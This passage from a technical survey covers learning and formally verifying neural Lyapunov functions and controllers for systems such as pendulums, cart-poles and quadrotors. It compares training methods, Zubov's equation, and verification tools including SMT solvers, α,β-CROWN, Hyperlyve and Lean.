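Chang and colleagues found their counterexamples with an SMT solver, which searches the whole region and can prove that it contains no violation. Running a solver in every round is slow, and according to Yang and colleagues, it restricted the early methods to simple controllers. They also report that the 2019 method had trouble with systems of more than two states and had the wrong equilibrium in its path-following example.

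Later methods use gradients to search for counterexamples. They start from random states, move each one in the direction that increases the violation, and bring it back if it leaves the region. This is fast on a graphics processor, but failing to find a counterexample doesn't prove that none exists. Yang and colleagues found such counterexamples good enough to guide training, so they run the slow verifier only after training.

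The verifier's input needs to be checked as carefully as the network. The 2023 method for discrete-time systems was supposed to verify a six-dimensional aircraft model at all states whose largest coordinate was between 0.1 and 1 in absolute value. Yang and colleagues found that the code applied this range to the smallest coordinate instead, so it skipped every state with any coordinate below 0.1 in absolute value. These states make up 47% of the box. After the developers corrected the code, training on this system no longer succeeded.

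### Why the training region limits the result

The early methods required V to decrease on a whole box around the target, then certified only the largest sublevel set of V inside the box. Yang and colleagues illustrate how this can leave out part of the box with a point in the plane that moves by x⁺ = x + 0.1u, with u = −x and V = xᵀx. Every trajectory that starts in the square with corners (±1, ±1) stays there and converges to the origin, but the largest sublevel set inside the square is the unit disc, which has an area of 3.14 compared with the square's 4.

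The requirement also makes training harder, because V has to decrease in corners of the box that no certificate will ever cover. On a planar quadrotor with six states, the gradient search then found counterexamples in every round. Yang and colleagues require the decrease only where V is below the certified level ρ. At a state x with successor x⁺, their violation is

max(0, min( max(0, V(x⁺) − (1 − κ)V(x)) + c₀H(x⁺), ρ − V(x) )),

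where H measures how far x⁺ lies outside the box and c₀ is a positive weight. The minimum is positive only if x is inside the set and either V fails to fall fast enough or the next state leaves the box. States with V ≥ ρ contribute nothing. The certified set can now reach the sides of the box, but it still cannot extend beyond them.

Some results come close to this limit. For the pendulum, Yang and colleagues and Shi and colleagues both use a box of ±12 in angle and speed, which has an area of 576, and the largest region that Shi and colleagues report has an area of 505. A larger box would allow a larger region, but it may also include states from which no controller can recover, and the designer does not know in advance where those states begin.

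### Zubov's equation

The Soviet mathematician Vladimir Zubov characterised the whole region of attraction with a single equation. For a closed loop x' = g(x) with its target at zero, suppose that a set A and a smooth function W on it satisfy

- W(0) = 0, and W lies strictly between 0 and 1 elsewhere in A,
- W tends to 1 at the boundary of A and at infinity,
- ∇W(x) · g(x) = −Ψ(x)(1 − W(x)) for some positive definite function Ψ.

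Then the target is asymptotically stable and A is exactly its region of attraction. The factor 1 − W makes the rate of decrease shrink to zero at the boundary. Trajectories that start on the boundary never reach the target, so W has to stay at 1 along them.

One solution has an explicit form, which Li and colleagues take from earlier work by Jun Liu and co-workers:

W(x) = tanh( a ∫₀^∞ ‖x(t)‖ᵖ dt ),

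where x(t) is the motion that starts at x, and a and p are positive constants. It satisfies ∇W · g = −a(1 + W)(1 − W)‖x‖ᵖ. The integral adds up the state's distance from the target over all future time. It is infinite for motions that never converge, and tanh turns infinity into 1.

For Tedrake's example x' = −x + x³, whose region of attraction is the interval from −1 to 1, the formula can be worked out by hand. With a = 1 and p = 2 the integral is −½ ln(1 − x²), and

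W(x) = x²/(2 − x²),

which reaches 1 exactly at x = ±1. The set W ≤ 0.99 covers all starts with |x| up to 0.997. A designer who had only V = x²/2 would have to find out separately at which level the decrease stops.

The integral of |x|^p over time is finite only if trajectories converge fast enough. For x' = −x³, x² decays only like 1/(2t), so the integral diverges for p = 2 but converges for any larger p.

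### The two-stage method

Zubov's function depends on the controller, so Li and colleagues learn the two together. Their V is a sigmoid of a network's output, so it stays between 0 and 1, like W. V is not exactly zero at the target, so the final check must exclude a small sublevel set there.

The first stage starts with a small box and repeats four steps.

1. Pick training states by gradient search, half of them inside the current estimate of the region (V ≤ c, with c just below 1) and half where V is close to 1. Random sampling would not provide this mix. For a cart-pole, a pendulum on a moving cart, the final region fills less than 1% of the box, so nearly all random states would lie outside.
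2. Train V to satisfy Zubov's equation and to match the tanh formula. Simulating every motion until it converges would take too long, so the method simulates for a short time T and uses the network's own value at the end: W(x) = tanh( a ∫₀ᵀ ‖x(t)‖ᵖ dt + tanh⁻¹ W(x(T)) ). About 50 steps of 0.001 seconds are often enough. Further terms keep V small at the target and close to 1 on the surface of a box twice as large.
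3. Train the controller to make ∇V · f as negative as possible, with V held fixed.
4. At intervals, simulate motions from inside the estimate and extend the box to the farthest states that the converging ones visit, plus a margin.

For the cart-pole, the box grew from ±0.4 in every coordinate to between ±3.6 and ±13.2. The second stage is ordinary counterexample-guided training, with a penalty that keeps the level sets from changing much.

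Li and colleagues trained versions of the method with different parts removed on the cart-pole and the planar quadrotor. With random sampling, or without the first stage, no run produced a controller that passed even the simulation test. With the first stage alone, all simulated motions from the estimated region converged in every run, but the gradient search always found states where V rose. In every run, the complete method passed the gradient search on both systems and the formal check on the cart-pole. The first stage therefore finds a working controller and the approximate shape of the region, and the second makes V provable as a Lyapunov function.

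The table gives the average volumes from their experiments, including their own reruns of the two earlier methods.

| System | States | Yang and colleagues | Shi and colleagues | Li and colleagues | Evidence for the last column |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, strong motor | 2 | 70.6 | 487.5 | 2,946.5 | proof |
| Path tracking, wide steering range | 2 | 24.1 | 15.3 | 122 | proof |
| Cart-pole | 4 | – | 0.93 | 306 | proof |
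| Planar quadrotor | 6 | 2.33 | 44.5 | 6.6 million | gradient search |
| Quadrotor in space | 12 | – | – | 1.2 billion | simulation |

For the planar quadrotor, Li and colleagues formally proved only that no motion leaves the smaller set V ≤ 0.2. For the three-dimensional quadrotor, longer gradient searches still found violations, so the evidence comes from simulation, where more than a million motions converged.

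### Controllers that see only measurements

All of these controllers receive the full state. Yang and colleagues also trained controllers that receive only sensor readings y = h(x), together with an *observer*, a network that estimates the state. The estimate x̂ follows

x̂⁺ = f(x̂, u) + N(x̂, y − h(x̂)) − N(x̂, 0).

If the estimate is exact, the two network terms cancel and the estimate stays exact. V depends on both the state and the estimation error, which doubles its input dimension. Training also needs a loss on the observer's one-step prediction, because otherwise the observer easily becomes unstable.

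They certified two such loops, which they describe as the first with formal guarantees for neural output feedback. One was a pendulum that measures only its angle and whose torque is limited to a third of the maximum gravitational torque. On the pendulum used here, that limit would be 3.27 newton-metres, too little to hold a tilt beyond 19 degrees. The other was a planar quadrotor that uses six lidar rays to keep its height above the ground. Its certified region had a volume of 6.7 × 10⁻⁹, about seven millionths of the box of volume 0.001 that contained it. The proof assumes exact measurements, so the only uncertainty is in the initial estimate.

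### Training on certified bounds

A verifier computes an upper bound on the violation over a whole box of states, and this bound can be positive even if the violation is zero at every state in the box. Counterexample-guided training does not use these bounds, so it can produce networks that are correct but very hard to verify. Shi and colleagues minimise the bounds themselves, which is possible because the bounds are differentiable functions of the weights.

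A bound over the entire training region would be far too loose, so the training set consists of small boxes that cover the region. After each pass, the program halves every box whose bound is still positive, along the coordinate that gives the lowest loss. For the planar quadrotor, the set grew from 46,000 boxes to 29 million in 1.5 hours of training. At the end, the bounds were enough to verify 95.6% of the boxes, and the verifier proved the rest by splitting them further.

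The certified volume for this quadrotor was 54.4, compared with 3.29 for Yang and colleagues, and the final check took 49 seconds instead of 1.1 hours. For the lidar-guided quadrotor, the volume increased 164-fold to 1.1 × 10⁻⁶, about a thousandth of the box's volume. Shi and colleagues had to give the verifier their 20 million training boxes for this result, because a check that started from scratch had not finished after 12 hours.

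### Building more structure into the networks

The designs from 2026 restrict the networks so that more properties hold before training begins. Ledesma Martin and Pauli compare several forms of V. One form is an *input-convex* network, whose sublevel sets are always convex. Another, the *Polyak-Łojasiewicz network* or PLNet, is

V(x) = ½‖G(x) − G(0)‖²,

where the architecture of G guarantees that it stretches every distance by a factor between μ and ν. It follows that V lies between μ²‖x‖²/2 and ν²‖x‖²/2. Each sublevel set V ≤ c therefore contains the ball of radius √(2c)/ν and lies inside the ball of radius √(2c)/μ. With μ = 0.5 and ν = 2, the larger ball is four times as wide as the smaller.

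After training on the box ±12, they extended the verified box ring by ring without retraining. They averaged the certified areas over five runs.

| V | Pendulum, first box | Pendulum, extended | Path tracking, first box | Path tracking, extended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PLNet | 132 | 821 | 13.6 | 24.2 |
| Quadratic | 60 | 324 | 12.1 | 55.8 |
| ReLU network plus ‖x‖₁ term | 25 | 112 | 7.4 | 8.6 |

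The first box for path tracking was ±3. The unstructured network did worst everywhere, and the quadratic function did best on the extended path-tracking region. An expressive V is therefore no advantage by itself, and it may be a disadvantage outside the states it was trained on. Lowering ν from 2 to 1, which forces the sets to be rounder, increased the extended pendulum area from 558 to 1,511 in a single run.

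Wei, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami (2026), in *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks*, limit how fast V and the controller can change. A network is *γ-Lipschitz* if its outputs for any two inputs differ by at most γ times the distance between those inputs. They build both networks from layers that never stretch distances and scale the result by γ. This also bounds the second and third derivatives of V, which lets a verifier rule out violations over larger boxes at once. They tested this in simulation on six systems, including a cart-pole, a planar quadrotor and a robot arm.

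V can be scaled to meet the limit, because any positive multiple of a Lyapunov function is also a Lyapunov function, but a controller cannot be rescaled in this way. The pendulum's motor must add more than 9.81 newton-metres per radian near upright to overcome gravity, so γ must exceed 9.81, and the controller −12θ − 3ω needs a γ of 12.4.

Liu (2026), in *Universal Approximation of Maximal Lyapunov Functions with Anchored Neural Networks*, deals with the hole that most checks leave around the target. The candidate is

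W(x) = tanh( V₀(x) e^(N(x) − N(0)) ),

where V₀ is a known Lyapunov function for the dynamics close to the target and N is a network. Near the target the exponential is close to 1, so V₀ determines the behaviour there, whatever the weights.

For the pendulum with the controller −12θ − 3ω, V₀ can be 5.29θ² + 2θω + ω². Near upright, V₀ falls at a rate of at least about 4.2 times the squared distance. The network's contribution to this rate shrinks with the cube of the distance, so the decrease in V₀ outweighs it close to upright. If the slope of N is at most 1, the candidate decreases at every state within 0.19 of upright. The check then only has to cover states farther away, and the proof establishes convergence to the upright state itself.

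Liu also proves that such functions can certify sets arbitrarily close to the whole region of attraction, even for some systems whose linearisation does not decide stability. One example has a cubic leading part for which no polynomial Lyapunov function exists. Verifiers proved the result for this system and for a model of two connected electrical generators, both with two states. For a system with ten states, the only evidence is that a check of about a million sampled states found no violation. Liu's method learns V for a fixed closed loop and doesn't train a controller.

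### Policies already trained by reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning produces a controller, or *policy*, along with a *value function* J, which estimates the total future cost from each state. J looks like a ready-made Lyapunov function, but the algorithms usually discount future costs by a factor γ < 1 per step (a different γ from the Lipschitz bound). If ℓ is the cost of the present step, then J(x) = ℓ(x) + γJ(x⁺), so

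J(x⁺) − J(x) = ((1 − γ)J(x) − ℓ(x))/γ.

The discounted total future cost J falls only where the present cost ℓ exceeds (1 − γ)J, where γ is the discount factor. With γ = 0.99, J rises wherever it is more than 100 times ℓ.

Long, Cortés and Atanasov (2025), in *Certifying Stability of Reinforcement Learning Policies using Generalized Lyapunov Functions*, change the condition as well as the function. A *generalized Lyapunov function* is zero at the target and positive elsewhere, and its values over the next M steps satisfy

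(1/M) Σᵢ σᵢ(x)V(xᵢ) < V(x),

where xᵢ is the state after i steps and the weights σᵢ are nonnegative and average at least 1. At least one of the next M values is then smaller than the present one, so V keeps reaching new lows even if it rises in between. An earlier example, in which positive states go to −2x and negative ones to −0.25x, shows the benefit. V = x² fails the usual condition there, but because two steps always halve the state, it passes with M = 2 and weights 0 and 2.

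Long and colleagues first study a linear system, x⁺ = 2x + u with cost x² + u². The optimal policy stabilises it whenever γ is above 1/3. An existing method, which adds a quadratic term to J and requires a decrease at every step, proves this only for γ above 0.81. With M = 2 the threshold for the proof drops to 0.62, and it approaches 1/3 as M grows. The gap between 0.81 and 1/3 comes from the method of proof, since in a linear system with one state, x² itself falls at every step whenever the loop is stable.

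For nonlinear systems, the method adds a trained network and a small quadratic term to the value function, and a second network supplies the weights. One test used a pendulum of 1 kg and 1 m whose motor can deliver only 2 newton-metres, so the policy has to swing it up. The condition held at all 10,000 sampled states for each of three policies, with M = 15. On a cart-pole swing-up, it held at all one million sampled states for two policies, with M = 20.

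These results come from tests, not proofs. For the pendulum, a proof over the full circle is impossible because the policy in this benchmark is a continuous function of the sine and cosine of the angle, so it must have a second rest state. If the pendulum starts there, V stays constant and the decrease condition fails. A random sample of 10,000 states will almost certainly miss that state.

Long and colleagues obtained formal proofs for controllers trained together with V, using fixed weights and at most three steps. The certified area for the pendulum increased from 42.9 with one step (M = 1) to 76.7 with two and 89.6 with three. On path tracking it increased only from 21.8 to 23.9, and on the planar quadrotor from 103 to 114. Because V may rise temporarily, a trajectory can leave the certified set before it returns, so the proof must also show that the intermediate states stay inside the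 training region. The check takes longer with each additional step.

### Comparing the reported volumes

In the cart-pole comparison of 306 with 0.93, the smaller number comes from a rerun by Li and colleagues in which only one of five runs succeeded. Shi and colleagues report 1.35 for their own model. Shi and colleagues trained on the box ±1, which has a volume of 16, so their method could not have produced a figure near 306. Much of the advantage comes from letting the box grow.

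Volume ratios also exaggerate differences in high dimensions. A ratio of 330 in four dimensions means the region is on average 4.3 times as wide in each direction. For the planar quadrotor, the ratio of about 150,000 in six dimensions means it is 7.3 times as wide. The quadrotor comparison is also between a region tested only by gradient search and a formally verified one.

Reruns of the same method can differ by more than the improvements that papers report. For the pendulum with the strong motor, Shi and colleagues report 239 for the method of Yang and colleagues, while the rerun by Li and colleagues averaged 71. Ratios within one table are therefore more reliable than numbers from two papers, provided the torque limits, training box and type of check are the same. Li and colleagues, however, compare a continuous-time system with discrete-time ones in the same table.

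A large certified area is also weak evidence that a controller is good. The pendulum areas count angles over several full turns and, in the largest training box, speeds up to 120 radians per second. For the pendulum used here, the energy argument with LaSalle's principle proved convergence from every state with a torque of at most 20 newton-metres, about twice gravity's largest torque, so the certified area is infinite. The areas from learned functions, obtained with up to 8.15 times gravity's largest torque, are useful for comparing training methods on a problem whose answer is known. No such simple argument is available for the cart-pole or the quadrotors.

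## Checking the conditions at every state

Training produces a candidate V that meets its conditions at every state the program tried, but Lyapunov's theorem requires the decrease condition to hold at all of the infinitely many states in the region. Some programs can determine whether it does, but some of their answers only appear to be proofs.

### What a million samples show

Suppose V rises only inside a small box of states, one hundredth as wide as the region in each of six coordinates. The box fills 10⁻¹² of the region, so a million random samples have about a one-in-a-million chance of hitting it. In twelve dimensions, a box one tenth as wide fills the same fraction. Such a box may contain a second equilibrium, where the system can come to rest away from the target.

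If a million samples contain no violation, then with 95% confidence violations fill less than about three millionths of the region. Ruling out violations between the samples requires a limit on how fast dV/dt can change. If dV/dt equals −m at a sample and its slope is at most L, it stays negative within a distance m/L of that sample. If these neighbourhoods cover the whole region, the samples prove that dV/dt is negative throughout it.

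Li and colleagues, who trained controllers for systems with up to twelve states, separate three grades of evidence:

- *Formal proof.* A verifier shows that the conditions hold at every state of the region.
- *Failed search for counterexamples.* A gradient search finds no state where V rises.
- *Simulated trajectories.* Random starts inside the claimed sublevel set all converge to the target.

Simulating trajectories tests the controller but not the Lyapunov function V. Every simulated trajectory can reach the target even if V increases at some states, as Li and colleagues saw after their first training stage.

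A failed search for violations is some evidence for V, but how much depends on how hard the violations are to find. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* included a benchmark, SoundnessBench, whose designers planted counterexamples that gradient searches rarely find. The verifier α,β-CROWN found 45 of them, while PyRAT found 7. PyRAT therefore missed at least 38, so its failure to find a counterexample did not prove that none existed.

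Optimisation can also be mistaken for verification. In the first paper on Hyperlyve, a tool for ReLU networks, Wayment, Yarbrough and colleagues (2026) described the method as sound and complete, meaning that both its "yes" and its "no" are always right. But the method tested the decrease condition by searching for the largest value of dV/dt with a sampling method that is guaranteed to find the maximum only as the number of samples grows without limit. With finitely many samples, the search can miss a violation, so finding none does not prove that the condition holds. In the same group's paper of November 2026, Yarbrough and colleagues acknowledge the gap and use certified bounds instead.

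### One interval by hand

For Tedrake's example x' = −x + x³ with V = x², the rate of change is

dV/dt = −2x² + 2x⁴.

Here the check covers all x between 0.1 and 0.5. *Interval bounds* treat each term separately. On this interval −2x² is at most −0.02 and 2x⁴ is at most 0.125, so dV/dt is at most 0.105. This bound is correct but inconclusive because it is positive. The true maximum is −0.0198. The bound is loose because it adds the largest values of the two terms, which occur at different points: x = 0.1 for −2x² and x = 0.5 for 2x⁴.

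Splitting the interval at 0.3 reduces this mismatch:

| Interval | Largest −2x² | Largest 2x⁴ | Bound on dV/dt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 to 0.5 | −0.02 | 0.125 | 0.105 |
| 0.1 to 0.3 | −0.02 | 0.0162 | −0.0038 |
| 0.3 to 0.5 | −0.18 | 0.125 | −0.055 |

Both halves pass, so V decreases along trajectories throughout the interval. Branch and bound automates this by computing a bound, splitting every piece that remains undecided, and repeating.

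Straight lines make better bounds than single numbers because they preserve the dependence on x. The curve −2x² bends downwards, so each of its tangents lies above it. The curve 2x⁴ bends upwards, so the chord between its end points lies above it. The tangent at x = 0.1 and the chord add up to −0.088x − 0.011, which is at most −0.0198 on the interval. This is the exact maximum, and it is negative, so the interval does not need to be split. The choice of tangent matters, since the one at the midpoint gives a bound of 0.060, which is too loose to show that the sum is negative. α,β-CROWN has similar free parameters in its bounds, which it adjusts by gradient ascent, and the α in its name stands for them.

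An interval that contains x = 0 never passes the check. On the interval from 0 to b, interval arithmetic gives an upper bound of 2b⁴ on dV/dt, which is positive however small b is. A tighter bound cannot help, because dV/dt is zero at x = 0, so no correct upper bound can be negative. If the program keeps halving the interval from 0 to 0.5, the piece containing zero always remains undecided. After 20 halvings, that piece runs from 0 to about 5 × 10⁻⁷.

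### The hole around the equilibrium

Every closed loop has this problem, so most checks leave out a small set around the equilibrium. Li and colleagues proved that if this set is a sublevel set V ≤ c₁, trajectories reach it and stay there.

Leaving out a box instead guarantees less than the size of the box suggests. For the pendulum with V = 5.29θ² + 2θω + ω², suppose the check omits all states with |θ| and |ω| up to 0.1. V reaches 0.083 at a corner of this box, so a motion may leave the box again and go anywhere in the ellipse V ≤ 0.083. This ellipse contains speeds up to 0.32, so the guaranteed bound on the final speed is about three times the 0.1 that the box suggests.

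A numerical tolerance has a similar effect. In an introductory example from their α,β-CROWN tutorial, Li and colleagues accept a candidate V if V(x⁺) − 0.9V(x) is below 10⁻⁶, where x⁺ is the next state. This allows V to rise slightly near the equilibrium. If the state stays where the check applies, the condition guarantees only that V eventually falls to about 10⁻⁶/0.1 = 10⁻⁵.

A separate quadratic proof can close the hole, as the pendulum's ellipse V ≤ 4.29 did for a ball of radius 0.2. To find out how large a hole it can cover, write the closed loop near the target as x' = Ax + r(x), with |r(x)| at most L|x|², and solve AᵀP + PA = −Q as for a linear system. If q is the smallest eigenvalue of Q and p the largest eigenvalue of P, then

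d(xᵀPx)/dt ≤ −q|x|² + 2pL|x|³,

which is negative for 0 < |x| < q/(2pL). The excluded set must lie inside an ellipse of xᵀPx that fits in this ball. In the one-dimensional example, factoring is enough. For |x| ≤ 0.5, −2x²(1 − x²) is at most −1.5x², which covers the piece that no amount of splitting could settle.

Anchored designs such as Liu's build a known local Lyapunov function into V. A ReLU network V can handle the region near the origin another way. For example, two ReLU neurons can represent V = |x|, and for positive x this gives dV/dt = dx/dt = −x + x³. On the interval from 0 to 0.5, x³ lies on or below its chord 0.25x, so dV/dt ≤ −0.75x, which is negative everywhere in the interval except at zero. A linear bound cannot prove this for V = x², because the −2x² term in dV/dt is flat at zero and every downward line through the origin lies below it for small positive x.

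Hyperlyve uses this property. Yarbrough and colleagues set the constants in the network's first layer to zero, so that its kinks pass through the target, and shift the output so that V is zero there. Because of rounding errors, they still leave out a box of half-width 10⁻⁶. They give the excluded radius as about 10⁻⁴ for the tool Fossil, 10⁻² for LyZNet and 0.1 for the two-stage method of Li and colleagues. Such a small gap has no practical importance, but without a local proof the check still proves only ultimate boundedness.

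### The exact condition on a box

Verifiers work on boxes, whereas the claim concerns a sublevel set. In the tutorial, Li and colleagues therefore turn "if the state is in the set, then V falls" into an "or" that must hold throughout a box B. The discrete-time condition from the first section then reads, for every x in B,

V(x) ≥ ρ, or both V(g(x)) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x) and g(x) ∈ B.

In continuous time there are two conditions:

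- At every x in B: ∇V(x) · g(x) ≤ −κV(x), or V(x) > c₂, or V(x) < c₁.
- At every x on the surface of B: g(x) · n(x) ≤ 0, or V(x) > c₂, where n(x) points straight out of the box.

The second condition stops motions from leaving the box. It requires that each coordinate not increase on the face where it is largest and not decrease on the face where it is smallest.

The surface condition can also enlarge the certified region. For the pendulum with the linear controller and the box |θ| ≤ 1, |ω| ≤ 3, V decreases wherever |θ| ≤ 1, by the hand calculation, and the largest complete ellipse in the box is V ≤ 4.29. Suppose c₂ is raised to 5.2. On the face θ = 1, V equals 4.29 + (1 + ω)², so the states with V ≤ 5.2 have speeds between −1.95 and −0.05. Because these speeds are negative, the angle decreases and the motion turns back into the box. The face θ = −1 is the mirror image, and the set V ≤ 5.2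 does not reach the faces ω = ±3, where V is at least 7.3. The part of this set inside the box is therefore forward invariant, and its area is 17% larger than that of the ellipse.

Hyperlyve has no such condition. Yarbrough and colleagues check that V is positive and decreases throughout a box, and conclude that the system is asymptotically stable throughout that box. One of their test systems is

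x₁' = −x₁ + x₁x₂,  x₂' = −x₂

on the box |x₁|, |x₂| ≤ 10. From the corner (10, 10), x₁ rises to about 8,100 before it returns. The motion leaves the box immediately and passes through states where nobody has checked V. This particular system converges from every state, so the conclusion is true, but the check does not prove it. The check proves convergence only from sublevel sets of V that fit inside the box. Computing the largest one would be cheap. V is linear on each piece of the box's surface, so its smallest value there occurs at a corner of one of the regions, and the program has already computed those corners.

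### SMT solvers and mixed-integer programs

An SMT solver checks the condition by testing its negation, that the region contains a state where V does not decrease. If the result is *unsat*, no such state exists and the condition holds. If it is *sat*, the solver returns a counterexample.

dReal, a solver for formulas with functions such as sine and tanh, can also answer *δ-sat*. This means that the question has a solution after a small relaxation by δ, and it settles nothing. For x' = −x + x³, suppose the check covers x from 0.01 to 0.5 with δ = 0.001. V falls at every one of these states. But the relaxed question asks for a state where dV/dt is at least −0.001, and every x between 0.01 and 0.022 is one. dReal may therefore answer δ-sat for a V that meets the condition.

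A *mixed-integer program* optimises a linear expression whose variables include some whole numbers. It can describe a ReLU neuron exactly with a switch b that is either 0 or 1. If the neuron's input z lies between l < 0 and u > 0, its output y satisfies

y ≥ 0,  y ≥ z,  y ≤ ub,  y ≤ z − l(1 − b).

With b = 1 these inequalities give y = z, and with b = 0 they give y = 0. The solver searches for the largest violation of the decrease condition, and V passes if the upper bound on this violation is below zero. Dai and colleagues used such programs in 2021. The method needs a piecewise linear plant or piecewise linear bounds on the plant. N neurons can have up to 2^N switch settings.

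### Bound propagation for networks

α,β-CROWN extends the tangent-and-chord calculation to whole networks. For a ReLU neuron with an input between l < 0 and u > 0, the upper line is u(z − l)/(u − l) and the lower line is αz, with any α between 0 and 1. Starting from the output, the program replaces each neuron by its upper or lower line, depending on the sign of the weight in front of it, and continues back to the state. The result is one linear function that bounds the whole expression, V and controller and plant together. Its extreme value over a box is easy to compute, and the whole pass takes about as long as computing a gradient.

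If the bound is inconclusive, the program splits the box. A good coordinate to split is the one with the largest product of width and slope in the linear bound, because halving it can improve the bound most. Smaller boxes also tighten the bound because more neurons stay on one side of their kink, where the linear approximation is exact. A graphics processor handles tens of thousands of boxes at once.

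α,β-CROWN begins with a quick gradient search for a counterexample, then tries a single bounding pass, and splits only if both leave the question open. It returns "verified", "falsified" or "unknown". "Unknown" means only that the time or iteration limit ran out, and the true answer may be either.

### Going through the regions one by one

A ReLU network divides the state space into polyhedra and is a linear function plus a constant on each one. Hyperlyve lists all of these regions. Starting from a known region, it finds the neighbour across each face by switching the neurons whose kink forms that face. It repeats this layer by layer. Regions inside different parent regions don't depend on one another, so many processor cores can work in parallel.

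On each region, V takes its smallest value at a corner, so checking a finite number of corners is enough to determine whether V is positive. The gradient of V is constant on each region, so the only nonlinearity in the decrease condition comes from the closed loop. Hyperlyve applies bound propagation to this simpler expression and uses the region's faces as constraints to tighten the bound.

Yarbrough and colleagues compared Hyperlyve with two general verifiers, α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck, on the same ReLU functions, with a limit of one hour. For a two-joint robot arm with a neural controller, Hyperlyve proved the conditions in 143 seconds, while both general verifiers ran out of time. For an almost correct candidate for the same arm, Hyperlyve found a counterexample in 13 seconds and α,β-CROWN found one in 3,160. Vibecheck was faster on the three-state Lorenz system, taking 8.4 seconds to Hyperlyve's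 11.7. Hyperlyve also returns a counterexample from every failing region, which is an advantage during training. An early candidate for the arm had 545 such regions.

Hyperlyve also verified epidemic models with seven to ten states in about 3 seconds each, while both other tools ran out of time. This is weak evidence that the method scales. The states are infection levels, which are never negative, so a weighted sum of them can serve as V when the outbreak dies out. The networks also needed at most 184 regions, whereas a network with two layers of 256 neurons and eight inputs had 6.4 million, and listing them took 16 minutes before any stability check. The guarantee that Hyperlyve always reaches an answer assumes unlimited branch and bound on every region.

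### Proofs checked in Lean

With all of these tools, the user must trust a large program. With Lean, a *proof assistant*, the user instead trusts a small kernel that checks every step of a written proof. In *LLM2Cert* (Cao, Song and colleagues, 2026), a language model proposes V as a formula, together with a controller if the task needs one. A program derives the inequalities to prove and runs SMT solvers for up to 30 seconds on each suitable one. For inequalities that the solvers do not settle, a language model writes a Lean proof and revises it using Lean's error messages. The program rejects proofs that contain placeholders or additional axioms.

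One of their examples is a safety task, in which a controlled oscillator must stay out of a disc around (2, 2). It is enough to show that the state moves inwards at every point of the unit circle. The inequality for this condition contains cos x₁, which the solvers Z3 and Yices do not support. dReal needs finite limits on the variables, which this task lacks, and cvc5 ran out of time. Lean accepted the third attempt at a proof. On the circle, the expression that must be positive has two terms that add up to at least 1, plus a cross term of at least −0.7 and a cosine term that is never negative, so it is at least 0.3.

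Cao and colleagues tested the system on 105 tasks that require the exact conditions, with no neighborhood of the equilibrium excluded. It solved 81, compared with 63 when the language model had a single attempt and no feedback. For 22 of the 81 certificates, SMT solvers alone left at least one inequality unresolved. The tasks include safety and forward invariance as well as stability, so 81 is not the number of stability proofs. The certificates are short formulas, and Lean would have to prove a much longer statement for a neural V with thousands of weights.

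| Tool | Proves the condition | Refutes it | Settles nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| SMT solver | unsat | sat, with a state | δ-sat, timeout |
| Mixed-integer program | Upper bound on the violation below zero | A state with a violation | Time limit with the sign still open |
| α,β-CROWN | verified | falsified, with a state | unknown |
| Hyperlyve | No counterexample in any region | A state for each failing region | Iteration limit reached in a region |
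| Lean | A proof that the kernel accepts | A proof of the opposite | No proof found |

### Times and limits

Li and colleagues ran dReal and α,β-CROWN on the same learned functions, all in continuous time.

| System | States | dReal | α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Van der Pol | 2 | 39,265 s | 3.9 s |
| Double integrator | 2 | 359 s | 3.0 s |
| Pendulum, strong motor | 2 | 1,480 s | 3.6 s |
| Pendulum, weak motor | 2 | 1,709 s | 3.9 s |
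| Path tracking, wide steering range | 2 | 114 s | 3.8 s |
| Path tracking, narrow steering range | 2 | 142 s | 3.7 s |
| Cart-pole | 4 | no answer | 76,443 s |
| Planar quadrotor, thin band only | 6 | – | 209,504 s |

For two states, α,β-CROWN was between 30 and 10,000 times as fast. Part of the gain comes from how it finds the levels c₁ and c₂. Earlier methods reran the whole check for each trial level. Li and colleagues instead look for counterexamples in the boxes with the worst bounds and move c₁ or c₂ just far enough to exclude them. This only shrinks the set of states to check, so the results for boxes that have already passed remain valid.

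The cart-pole took 21 hours, about 20,000 times as long as the two-state systems. One reason is that the decrease condition multiplies the slope of V by the dynamics for each state and adds up the products, which are hard to bound tightly. If two factors each range between −r and r, the best linear bounds on their product are off by r² in the middle of the box. Splitting the box in half along every coordinate reduces each error by a factor of four, but produces 16 boxes with four states, 64 with six and 4,096 with twelve.

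Li and colleagues proved that V decreases for the planar quadrotor, but only for states where V lies between 0.2 and 0.20001. The proof took 58 hours. It shows that no motion can leave the set V ≤ 0.2, so the set is forward invariant, but it does not show that motions inside the set converge. Their much larger region for this system and their regions for two other six-state aircraft models rest on a search that found no counterexamples, and their region for the twelve-state quadrotor rests on simulation.

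The discrete-time conditions avoid multiplying the Lyapunov function's gradient by the dynamics, which partly explains why Shi and colleagues could check a planar quadrotor in 49 seconds. Their region was also far smaller, and they had trained the networks to have tight bounds.

### The stability benchmark of VNN-COMP 2026

The competition's stability benchmark uses the planar quadrotor with ReLU-network flight dynamics from the first section. Each of the benchmark's 80 instances covers one random ring c₁ < V(x) < c₂.

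| Tool | Proved | Refuted | Penalised answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 68 | 12 | 0 |
| Vibecheck | 68 | 12 | 0 |
| NNV | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| Agate | 0 | 0 | 8 |

α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck solved every instance, and no other tool proved a single one. Refuting a condition takes one bad state, which a search may find, whereas a proof has to cover the whole ring in six dimensions. Because the organisers chose the rings at random, 68 proved rings do not combine into a certified region. A region of attraction would need rings that cover every level from c₁ to c₂ without a gap, and the 12 refuted instances show that this V does not have the required property everywhere.

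### Rounding errors and wrong answers

Many verification algorithms assume exact arithmetic, but computers round their results. This matters most near the equilibrium, where V is tiny. Suppose V is the difference between two network outputs close to 1. In 32-bit arithmetic, numbers just below 1 are about 6 × 10⁻⁸ apart, so the computer cannot resolve smaller values of V. For V = x², this affects all states with |x| below 0.00024. In 64-bit arithmetic, the limit on |x| drops to about 10⁻⁸.

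A designer can require dV/dt < −ε instead of dV/dt < 0, with ε larger than any possible rounding error. This enlarges the region around the equilibrium that the proof does not cover. With ε = 10⁻⁶, the proof for x' = −x + x³ and V = x² covers only states with |x| above about 0.0007.

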